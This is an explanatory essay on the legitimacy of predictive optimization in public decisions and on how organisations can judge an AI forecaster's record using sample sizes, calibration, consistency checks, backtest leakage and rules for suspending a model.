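| Whether to investigate a family (Allegheny Family Screening Tool) | Whether a child is being mistreated | Foster care or repeated reports within two years |
| Whether to interview or hire an applicant (HireVue) | Job performance | Success after joining the firm |
| Whether to offer a student support (Navigate) | Risk of dropping out | Varies, for example whether the student is still enrolled next autumn |

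Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers promise that these tools are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public accepts the tools because of those promises.
2. Keeping the promises is therefore a minimum condition for using the tools legitimately.
3. Seven recurring flaws prevent the tools from keeping them.
4. The flaws come from basing decisions on predictions about individuals, so better engineering can't remove them.
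5. Such a tool should therefore count as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

Three of the flaws concern what the model learns. A good prediction may not show which action would help, the recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters, and the people in the training data may differ from those the tool is used on. The other flaws are that social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people have no good way to challenge a decision, and some people learn to game the tool. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases.

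The child-protection tool shows how several of these flaws can combine. It learned mainly from families who used public services, so it may partly be predicting poverty. A high score brings an investigation, which makes officials more likely to take the child into care, and that removal counts as a correct prediction. The developers first compared the tool's accuracy to a mammogram's, then found that data leakage had inflated their accuracy estimates.

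Limits to prediction support the third premise in two ways. First, they make claims of high accuracy false. Epic, a hospital software company, said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study measured 0.63. Second, weak predictions are unfair to individuals, because people with the same true risk can be placed in different risk groups and treated differently.

The second premise is weaker than it looks because it applies only to tools that developers oversell. A court could honestly announce that its algorithm ranks defendants correctly 71% of the time and that its judges do worse. The court would then break no promise, and poor accuracy alone wouldn't make the tool illegitimate. Some of the evidence against the tools' accuracy is also weaker than it seems. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending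 as well as COMPAS. *Man and machine* notes that those people learned after each guess whether they were right, and that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

The fourth premise is also too strong, because Wang and colleagues suggest remedies, such as simpler models and experiments that measure the effect of the decision. They reply that these changes make a system less like predictive optimization, but that is partly a matter of definition. In the 2024 journal version, they say that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms", instead of calling it presumptively illegitimate.

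Despite these objections, it is still reasonable to put the burden of proof on the agency, even if many tools would pass. The agency chooses the tool and holds the records, while a family under investigation has neither the data nor the money to test it.

### Officials, fixed rules and lotteries

One reply to the critics is that officials without a tool are also inaccurate, and less consistent. In New York, the strictest fifth of judges released about 61% of defendants, compared with 83% for the most lenient fifth. Both groups saw similar cases, so a defendant's chance of release already depended partly on which judge was on duty.

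Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. Releasing people in order of how likely the model thought judges were to release them gave better results than the judges' real decisions. If the judges had been making good use of what they saw in court, the model should have done worse. Evidently, they departed from their usual practice mostly because of noise.

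*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of hiring, presents a model in which an algorithm can overcome the bias in past human decisions if those decisions were inconsistent enough. An inconsistent recruiter will hire a few people from a group they usually reject, and the firm then learns how those people perform.

But officials' inconsistency is a reason to use any consistent method, not necessarily machine learning. In the New York study, the machine-learning algorithm's gains were 25% larger than those of logistic regression, a much simpler statistical formula, so the simpler formula achieved about four-fifths of the benefit. A legislature might reasonably give up the remaining fifth for a rule that defendants and their lawyers can read.

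Wang and colleagues also suggest rules based on categories. When covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority by age, occupation and medical condition instead of calculating each person's risk of death. Age still served as a rough predictor of that risk. People could work out when their turn would come and argue about whether health workers should go first.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a partial lottery, in which everyone above a minimum standard has an equal chance. This suits scarce benefits such as college places or research grants when forecasts can't distinguish among the qualified applicants. They accept that it may not suit bail. A lottery also produces the missing outcomes, so an agency can compare winners with losers to find out whether its help works, and for whom.

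### When more help is worth more than better prediction

Suppose that 100 of a district's 1,000 pupils will drop out, that it can tutor 100 pupils, and that tutoring prevents half the dropouts among those who get it. The district could choose the pupils in three ways:

| How the district chooses | Future dropouts tutored | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone in the two schools with the most dropouts | 24 | 12 |
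| Highest predicted risk | 30 | 15 |

A model that found 36 future dropouts instead of 30 would keep three more pupils in school. Adding 30 tutoring places for the next riskiest pupils would do the same, if a fifth of them would otherwise drop out. The district should compare the costs of these two options before paying for a better model. If the tutoring doesn't work, none of the options in the table will prevent any dropouts.

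In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly ten years of data to evaluate Wisconsin's early warning system. The system sorted pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data couldn't rule out no effect. The researchers also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently using only facts about schools and districts, because a pupil's surroundings account for so much of the risk. If so, the individual scores add little, even though they are accurate.

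In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used mathematical models and German data on long-term unemployment to compare improving predictions with expanding capacity to reach more people. Better prediction tends to help most when existing forecasts explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most social forecasts lie in between, where reaching more people often does more good. The better choice still depends on local costs, and improving the forecast is the only option for an agency that can't expand.

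### Why people reject algorithms when outcomes are uncertain

People may refuse an algorithm even when it makes fewer errors. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. Participants cared more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss than about an equal difference between two large misses. They therefore favoured methods that seemed to offer a chance of a nearly perfect answer, and were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict.

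Suppose an algorithm's forecast of when a pump will fail is always wrong by 20 days. A mechanic is exactly right one time in three and wrong by 40 days otherwise, an average miss of about 27 days. If a manager's annoyance grows with the square root of the miss, it averages 4.5 with the algorithm and 4.2 with the mechanic. The manager will choose the mechanic, even though the mechanic's forecasts are further off on average.

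In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "objective ignorance" to mean everything relevant that a forecaster doesn't know, whether it is unknowable or merely missing. This roughly determines the lowest error possible with the information available. They argue that people underestimate their objective ignorance because a confident intuition feels like knowledge. An official who believes that good judgment could get nearly every case right will see an algorithm's many errors as a reason to reject it, even though the official would make more.

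These findings explain some of the resistance from people who use forecasts, but less of the opposition from the people being judged. A defendant who asks for a human judge may want the chance to explain something, and a lower average error doesn't provide that.

### Fairness, explanation and appeal

Studies of accuracy can show whether a tool ranks people better than officials do, whether a simple formula would do as well and whether overrides help, but not how many missed court dates justify jailing one more person. In one of the New York simulations, judges received warnings about defendants whose predicted risk was above a threshold, which ranged from 31% to 40%. If the judges had obeyed every warning, about 54 to 61 of every 100 extra people they jailed would have returned to court if released. More accurate forecasts would reduce that number, but someone would still have to decide how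 large a number is acceptable.

Fairness between groups also involves a choice. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated high-risk miss court and 10% of those rated low-risk do. Group A has 20 high-risk people and Group B has 50. In Group A, 80 people would attend court, and the tool rates 8 of them high-risk, or 10%. In Group B, 65 would attend, and it rates 20 of them high-risk, or 31%. A rating means the same thing in both groups, but people who would attend court are about three times as likely to be rated high-risk if they are in Group B.

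A perfect forecaster would avoid this conflict by making no errors in either group. With real forecasts, scores can't have the same meaning in both groups and also produce equal rates of false alarms, unless the groups miss court equally often. A study can measure the effects of each option. In New York, Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90% of those jailed under an algorithm that made no use of race, instead of 89%. Kleinberg and colleagues found that other versions could lower that share while still reducing missed court dates. Whether the court should use one of those versions is a political and legal question.

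Explanation and appeal matter most when the records contain mistakes. A glitch in the Allegheny tool gave some families the wrong scores, and the families didn't know, so they couldn't object. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led officials to wrongly accuse about 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and the government eventually resigned. An effective appeal would have caught some of these errors. Wang and colleagues point out that appeals also use up part of the savings from automation, so an agency should include their cost when it compares a tool with its staff.

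An appeal can't prove a forecast wrong the way it can correct a false entry in a criminal record. Someone jailed because of a 60% risk of missing court can't show that they would have appeared, because they never get the chance. This is a reason to require more certainty before imposing a burden such as jail than before offering a benefit such as tutoring, where an error mostly means a wasted place.

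Courts can avoid part of the dispute by lowering the risk that defendants miss court instead of predicting it. Narayanan and Salganik note that many people miss court for innocent reasons, such as looking after a child, and suggest that the state could provide childcare. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminders reduced missed appearances, and a court can send reminders to every defendant without ranking them by risk.

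## Judging delegated decisions when outcomes are noisy, slow or unique

An organisation that lets an AI decide still has to find out whether the AI decides well. This takes longest for tasks with a high error floor, because luck strongly affects every result.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an AI's yes-or-no forecasts are right 60% of the time and an engineer's 55% of the time, and the two work on separate cases. The number of cases each of them needs is

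n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the judges are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 1,530 cases for each judge. Telling 95% from 90% takes only about 430 each, because results vary less when nearly all of them are successes.

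If the utility repairs 200 pumps a year and divides them between the AI and the engineer, the first comparison will take more than 15 years. The seller will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

Having both judges forecast every pump is usually faster. Only the pumps that exactly one of them gets right then affect the result. If the AI alone is right on 12.5% of pumps and the engineer alone on 7.5%, about 620 pumps, or three years of repairs, are enough. The engineer has to write down a forecast before seeing the AI's, even for pumps that the AI will decide.

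Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can reduce the number of cases needed by much more. Suppose, for this example only, that 45% of gritty-water pumps survive instead of 50%. An AI with the water reports forecasts 90% for clean water and 45% for gritty, while an engineer without them forecasts 67.5% for every pump. Counted as yes-or-no answers, the AI is right 72.5% of the time and the engineer 67.5%. They give opposite answers for every gritty-water pump, so detecting this five-point lead takes about 1,560 pumps judged by both. With Brier scores it takes about 105, because the AI also gets credit for being surer about clean water. Brier scores lose this advantage if both judges are equally confident about every case.

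Language models add noise by answering the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons this noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers helps. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The gain is probably smaller for forecasts, because asking again doesn't reduce the noise from chance events, such as whether a pump breaks.

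All these numbers assume independent cases. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the same precision would take about nine times as many questions. A drought that breaks many pumps at once has a similar effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit related cases. Someone who thinks an election is a toss-up can pick a winner and base every other political forecast on that guess. Half the time, the guess will be right and this forecaster will score better than a more honest one.

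Published comparisons are often too small or overstate their precision. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of one AI system on 64 prediction markets, which its developers said was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Comparing many models also makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a ranking of nine language models, each tested on 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant, although a test that compared answers question by question might have confirmed some of them.

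The 5% significance standard suits a published claim better than a choice between two affordable options. Suppose the AI is right five percentage points more often than the other judge on 200 pumps that both assessed, and that exactly one of them was right on 20% of those pumps. The lead isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.11), but if the utility had no reason to favour either judge beforehand, there is about a 94% chance that the AI is better. If the AI is also cheaper, the utility has good enough reason to start using it while the record grows. A hospital should require stronger evidence, because its mistakes do more harm.

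### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. If the AI returns 100 clean-water pumps to service, about ten will fail even if every decision was right. A manager who treats each failure as a mistake will soon stop trusting a sound model, and may never notice a reckless decision about a pump that happened to last.

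A bad result is still some evidence of a bad decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI misread a water report and the pump is actually in gritty water. If the pump fails, that chance rises to 36%, which justifies checking the report, although bad luck is still the more likely explanation.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions about events in late 2025. On 89 questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The team could not tell whether the agent's sources lacked a crucial fact, the question was too hard for the agent, or something unlikely had happened.

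Expert forecasters then read the agent's reasoning on 130 questions where it had done badly and found significant strategic reasoning errors in only 24. To limit hindsight bias, the team chose some of these questions because a better AI forecaster had scored higher on them. This helps only partly, since the outcome also affects which forecaster scores higher. An organisation can avoid more of the bias by reviewing a random sample of decisions and hiding the outcomes from the reviewers.

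### Checks that don't wait for outcomes

If a year is too long to wait, the utility can test the AI's calibration on shorter forecasts, such as whether each pump will last another month. These tests give weak evidence at first, because only about five of 200 pumps will fail in a month if failures are spread evenly over time. A good short-term record also may not carry over to longer forecasts. In the Freeciv tests, the more capable models were more accurate at 30 turns but less accurate at 210.

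A good record on one subject does not guarantee skill on another. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that GPT-5 answered 84% of geopolitical questions correctly but only 52% of sports questions. With 25 questions on each subject, the margins of error are about 14 points for geopolitics and 20 for sports. Some of the gap may also come from the questions, since a subject is easier when most of the answers are "no".

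Another check is whether related forecasts are consistent. A pump can't be more likely to last a year than to last six months. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured such contradictions by how much a trader could make by betting against them. For example, a forecaster who gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and accepts bets at those odds, will lose money whoever wins.

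Researchers tested ten kinds of consistency on several models. The most informative check was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, should equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, where lower is better, so more consistent models tended to be more accurate. On questions generated from news stories, the correlation was 0.71. Checking that the chances of an event and its opposite added up to 100% was less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions. A model that answers 50% to everything passes that check but fails the one about A and B, because 50% of 50% is 25%. The study covered few models, all now old, and stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

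A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, a model that ignores water quality might give each of two pumps at the same site a 70% chance of surviving, and put the chance that both survive at 49%. These are consistent, but the pumps share the same water, so the true chance that both survive is 53%.

Forcing forecasts to agree doesn't reliably improve them either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. Asking an untrained language model to reconcile related forecasts removed every contradiction the team measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. The team then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind the forecasts before adjusting them. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7%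 without the reasoning. Contradictions are therefore most useful for showing where to look for mistakes.

Some tests find few contradictions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two consistency measures. This may be because those measures compare a model's probabilities for the outcomes of one event, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked about each related event separately.

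Reviewers can also find mistakes by reading the reasoning before the outcome is known. In October 2025, a Nigerian lecturers' union held a two-week warning strike. Its president said at a press conference that the next stage would involve "no going back", but also that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. The agent in the study by Liptay and colleagues gave a 72% chance of a long national strike. A better forecaster gave 30%, and no such strike took place. A reviewer who read the whole press conference could have questioned the 72% in October.

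### Replaying old cases

Replaying past cases gives results immediately, but the test is unfair if the AI has already seen the answers, which is more likely for public events. The utility's private records are fairly safe to use, provided the utility removes anything staff added after the forecast date.

Paleka and colleagues list several ways in which answers leak:

- The choice of question can give the answer away. Someone asked in 2025 to replay a forecast of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could tell that the answer must be no, since a yes could not have been known until 2026.
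- Search engines apply date limits unreliably. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 gave prominence to pages on American politics, because the date became politically important in 2021.
- A model may know about events after its official cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly ends.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events removes only part of the advantage that knowledge gives it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only information from before 2023. This removed 48% of the gap between their scores on events they might have learned about and their scores on events after their training cutoffs. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, yet the models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore reveal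 a mistake, but it can't prove that the forecast didn't use later information.

The 48% comes from comparing different sets of questions, which is risky. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs. Four of them still did better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors usually take for leakage, probably because a model has more relevant information about the world just after its training ends than a year later. Comparing models on the same questions gives stronger evidence. On events from late 2024, Li and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.136 for a DeepSeek model trained on later data and 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was earlier. The two scored about equally on events after both models' cutoffs.

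Even a partial leak of the outcome can remove most of a forecast's measured error. If an honest forecast is 70% and a vague memory of the outcome moves it halfway to the truth, to 85%, the Brier score falls by three-quarters, from 0.09 to 0.0225. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers.

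### When a record stops applying

An error floor or a calibration record describes the period it came from. Suppose a drought raises the share of the utility's pumps in gritty water from 50% to 80%. The floor rises from 0.17 to about 0.22, so even a perfect model's score gets worse. Suppose instead the mix stays the same but the grit becomes coarser, and only 30% of gritty-water pumps survive. A model that still forecasts 50% for them is now wrong. An increase in the Brier score alone doesn't show which change has happened.

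Fauriat describes the same danger for medical models. A model may pass every test on patients like those in its training data, then fail at a hospital that treats more severe cases. The earlier tests could not have revealed this failure because they included no such patients.

Forecasters of AI progress may also have good records that don't transfer to new questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that some of them earned their reputations by extending technical trends, but that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens. For example, the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots and AI assistants, but also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a few predictions by a small group of people.

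Forecasts can also change their own outcomes. Suppose the utility gives extra maintenance to every pump with a 50% forecast chance of survival, and 80% of those pumps survive. The model looks 30 points too pessimistic, even though its forecasts prompted the maintenance that saved pumps. If the utility instead stops maintaining these pumps, perhaps only 20% will survive. A model retrained on the new records will forecast 20%, and its Brier score for these pumps will improve from 0.25 to 0.16, even though the utility's own decision caused the low survival rate.

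To avoid this problem, a forecast should include the planned action, as in "50% with ordinary maintenance". Among pumps whose failure would do little harm, the utility can also choose some at random to receive ordinary maintenance regardless of the forecast. With 100 such pumps, it could estimate the survival rate to within about ten percentage points.

### When to withdraw a delegation

Several signs can appear before a full record of outcomes is available:

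| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| More cases unlike the training cases | New kinds of pump, site or user |
| Stated probabilities drift away from early results | Changed conditions, or maintenance that depends on the forecast |
| A smaller lead over the current base rate | Missing or faulty inputs |
| More disagreement between the AI and the engineer | Cases where only one of them has changed |
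| Different answers to a fixed set of old cases | A new version of the model |

For the last of these, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a helpful control, comparing two sets of answers from an unchanged model to show how much answers vary by chance.

The utility should set its rule for withdrawing the model before problems appear. Suppose 50 pumps complete their year each quarter, half of them from each kind of water. A sound model that uses the water reports should predict 15 failures, give or take about three. The utility might review the model if 21 or more pumps fail in a quarter and suspend it if 24 or more do. If failures are independent, a sound model has about a 30% chance of being reviewed at least once in three years, but less than a 3% chance of being suspended. If the true failure rate rose to 50%, the utility would suspend the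 model within two quarters nearly 90% of the time.

During the suspension, the utility should compare the AI with the engineer on the same recent pumps, because a drought may have hurt the performance of both, and the engineer may be doing even worse than the AI. It should also avoid running an ordinary significance test after every new result and stopping at the first alarm, which makes false alarms much more common than 5%. Confidence sequences are error ranges that stay valid however often someone checks the results.

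If a single mistake could be disastrous, an unexplained change in the model or its inputs is reason enough to suspend the model. The organisation should not wait for a statistical alarm.

### Decisions without comparable cases

All these methods need comparable cases. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer with thousands of similar customers faces risk. A water utility deciding whether to replace all its wells with one desalination plant for the next 40 years faces something closer to uncertainty, because the result depends on future politics, prices and technology.

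People can still give a probability for such an outcome and use it to make a decision, but a single result barely tests that probability. If one forecaster says 30%, another says 60%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the second by only two to one.

There is also no sharp line between Knight's two categories. Every question in a forecasting contest is about an event that happens only once, yet forecasters build up records over hundreds of such questions. Those records are relevant to a new election but much less so to a 40-year investment, for which neither people nor AI systems have many completed forecasts.

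The categories themselves may also be wrong, which Fauriat treats as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside chance and ignorance about probabilities. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks' risk models left out the possibility that mortgages in many places would default at the same time. Fauriat recommends methods such as premortems and reviews by critics.

Mistaken categories often leave evidence outside the model, so this worry doesn't make every model hopeless. If the utility records a pump as working when it delivers half the water it should, the villagers will complain. A person who hears the complaints, or an AI with access to them, can correct the definition of "working", but neither can do much about a problem that has left no evidence.

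### Reasoning against the data

Communications of the ACM's *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* argues that people should keep certain decisions because AI learns from past data, and important decisions may require someone to reject what that data suggests, form a theory, and run an experiment that produces new data. The column calls this "counter-to-data" reasoning. Its main example is Airbnb, whose founders proposed letting strangers stay in people's homes. Investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea, and no data showed that it would work. The founders thought it could work if they solved the problem of trust, for instance with ratings, and they tested this by building the service.

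Airbnb's success is weak evidence about how to make decisions, because few people write about the founders who ignored the data and failed. The investors' forecast may have been reasonable even if their decision was wrong. An investment with a 5% chance of returning 100 times its cost will probably fail, but it returns five times its cost on average. An AI could therefore forecast a 5% chance of success and still recommend investing, or running a cheap experiment first.

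The column also cites research in which disagreement among expert judges was the best predictor of a startup's eventual value, and treats this as something AI captures poorly. But this relationship is itself a pattern in past data, and a model could use the judges' disagreement as an input. The column's stronger evidence is that venture capital firms using data-driven methods tend to choose startups resembling earlier ones, and that such startups are less likely to become major successes.

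The column's evidence that AI can't solve unfamiliar problems is out of date. It comes from simple word puzzles and ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which people still beat the best models in 2024. AI has since solved open mathematical problems, whose solutions could not have been in its training data.

Unlike puzzles and proofs, though, most strategic decisions don't have answers that someone can check. Forecasts of new events are a closer test. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents forecast 330 events from January to March 2026, all after the models' training cutoffs, while reading the news day by day. The agents had to think of the possible answers themselves. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, had the right answer as its final first choice 25% of the time. When it was wrong, it gave its answer at least a 50% chance in 27% of cases, so it was often overconfident.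 Several other agents scored worse than if they had made no forecasts.

The test doesn't show whether people would have done better on the full set. A few of the questions also appeared on Polymarket. GPT-5.5 moved ahead of the market on some, such as who would win the Super Bowl, but did much worse on others, such as the Grammy awards. Professional forecasters and the best bots have scored about equally on recent events, so an event's being unfamiliar is not by itself a good reason to prefer a person.

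People also lack a record on most unique decisions. A chief executive may oversee three large mergers in a career, and a minister may face one pandemic. Neither has enough cases to show a five-point advantage over anyone, and success in earlier posts may reflect luck or easier problems. People and AIs therefore both need to be trusted for some other reason, and confidence and seniority aren't enough. People's lack of a record isn't by itself a reason to let an AI take over.

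### Where a record can earn trust

An AI's judgment can earn trust if the AI gives probabilities in advance, someone records the outcomes whatever the decision, and there are enough similar cases to compare its judgment with the real alternative. New cases must also resemble the old ones closely enough, and the organisation must be able to take the decision back. Pump repairs meet these conditions. So do many hospital and business decisions, though the evidence may take years to gather.

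Decisions that carry a small risk of disaster are much harder to judge. If an AI makes n independent decisions without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a disaster. If even one disaster would be unacceptable, nobody can responsibly collect that record by letting the AI decide. Simulations can find faults, but they include any wrong assumptions their designers made about the world.

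Outcome records can't show that an AI made the right choice when nobody can observe what the alternative would have led to and there are no similar cases to use instead. They also can't show this when results arrive long after the decision, or when people disagree about what counts as success. In 2066 the utility can learn whether its desalination plant still works, but not what would have happened over those 40 years if it had kept the wells. By then, the model that made the forecast will have been out of use for decades.
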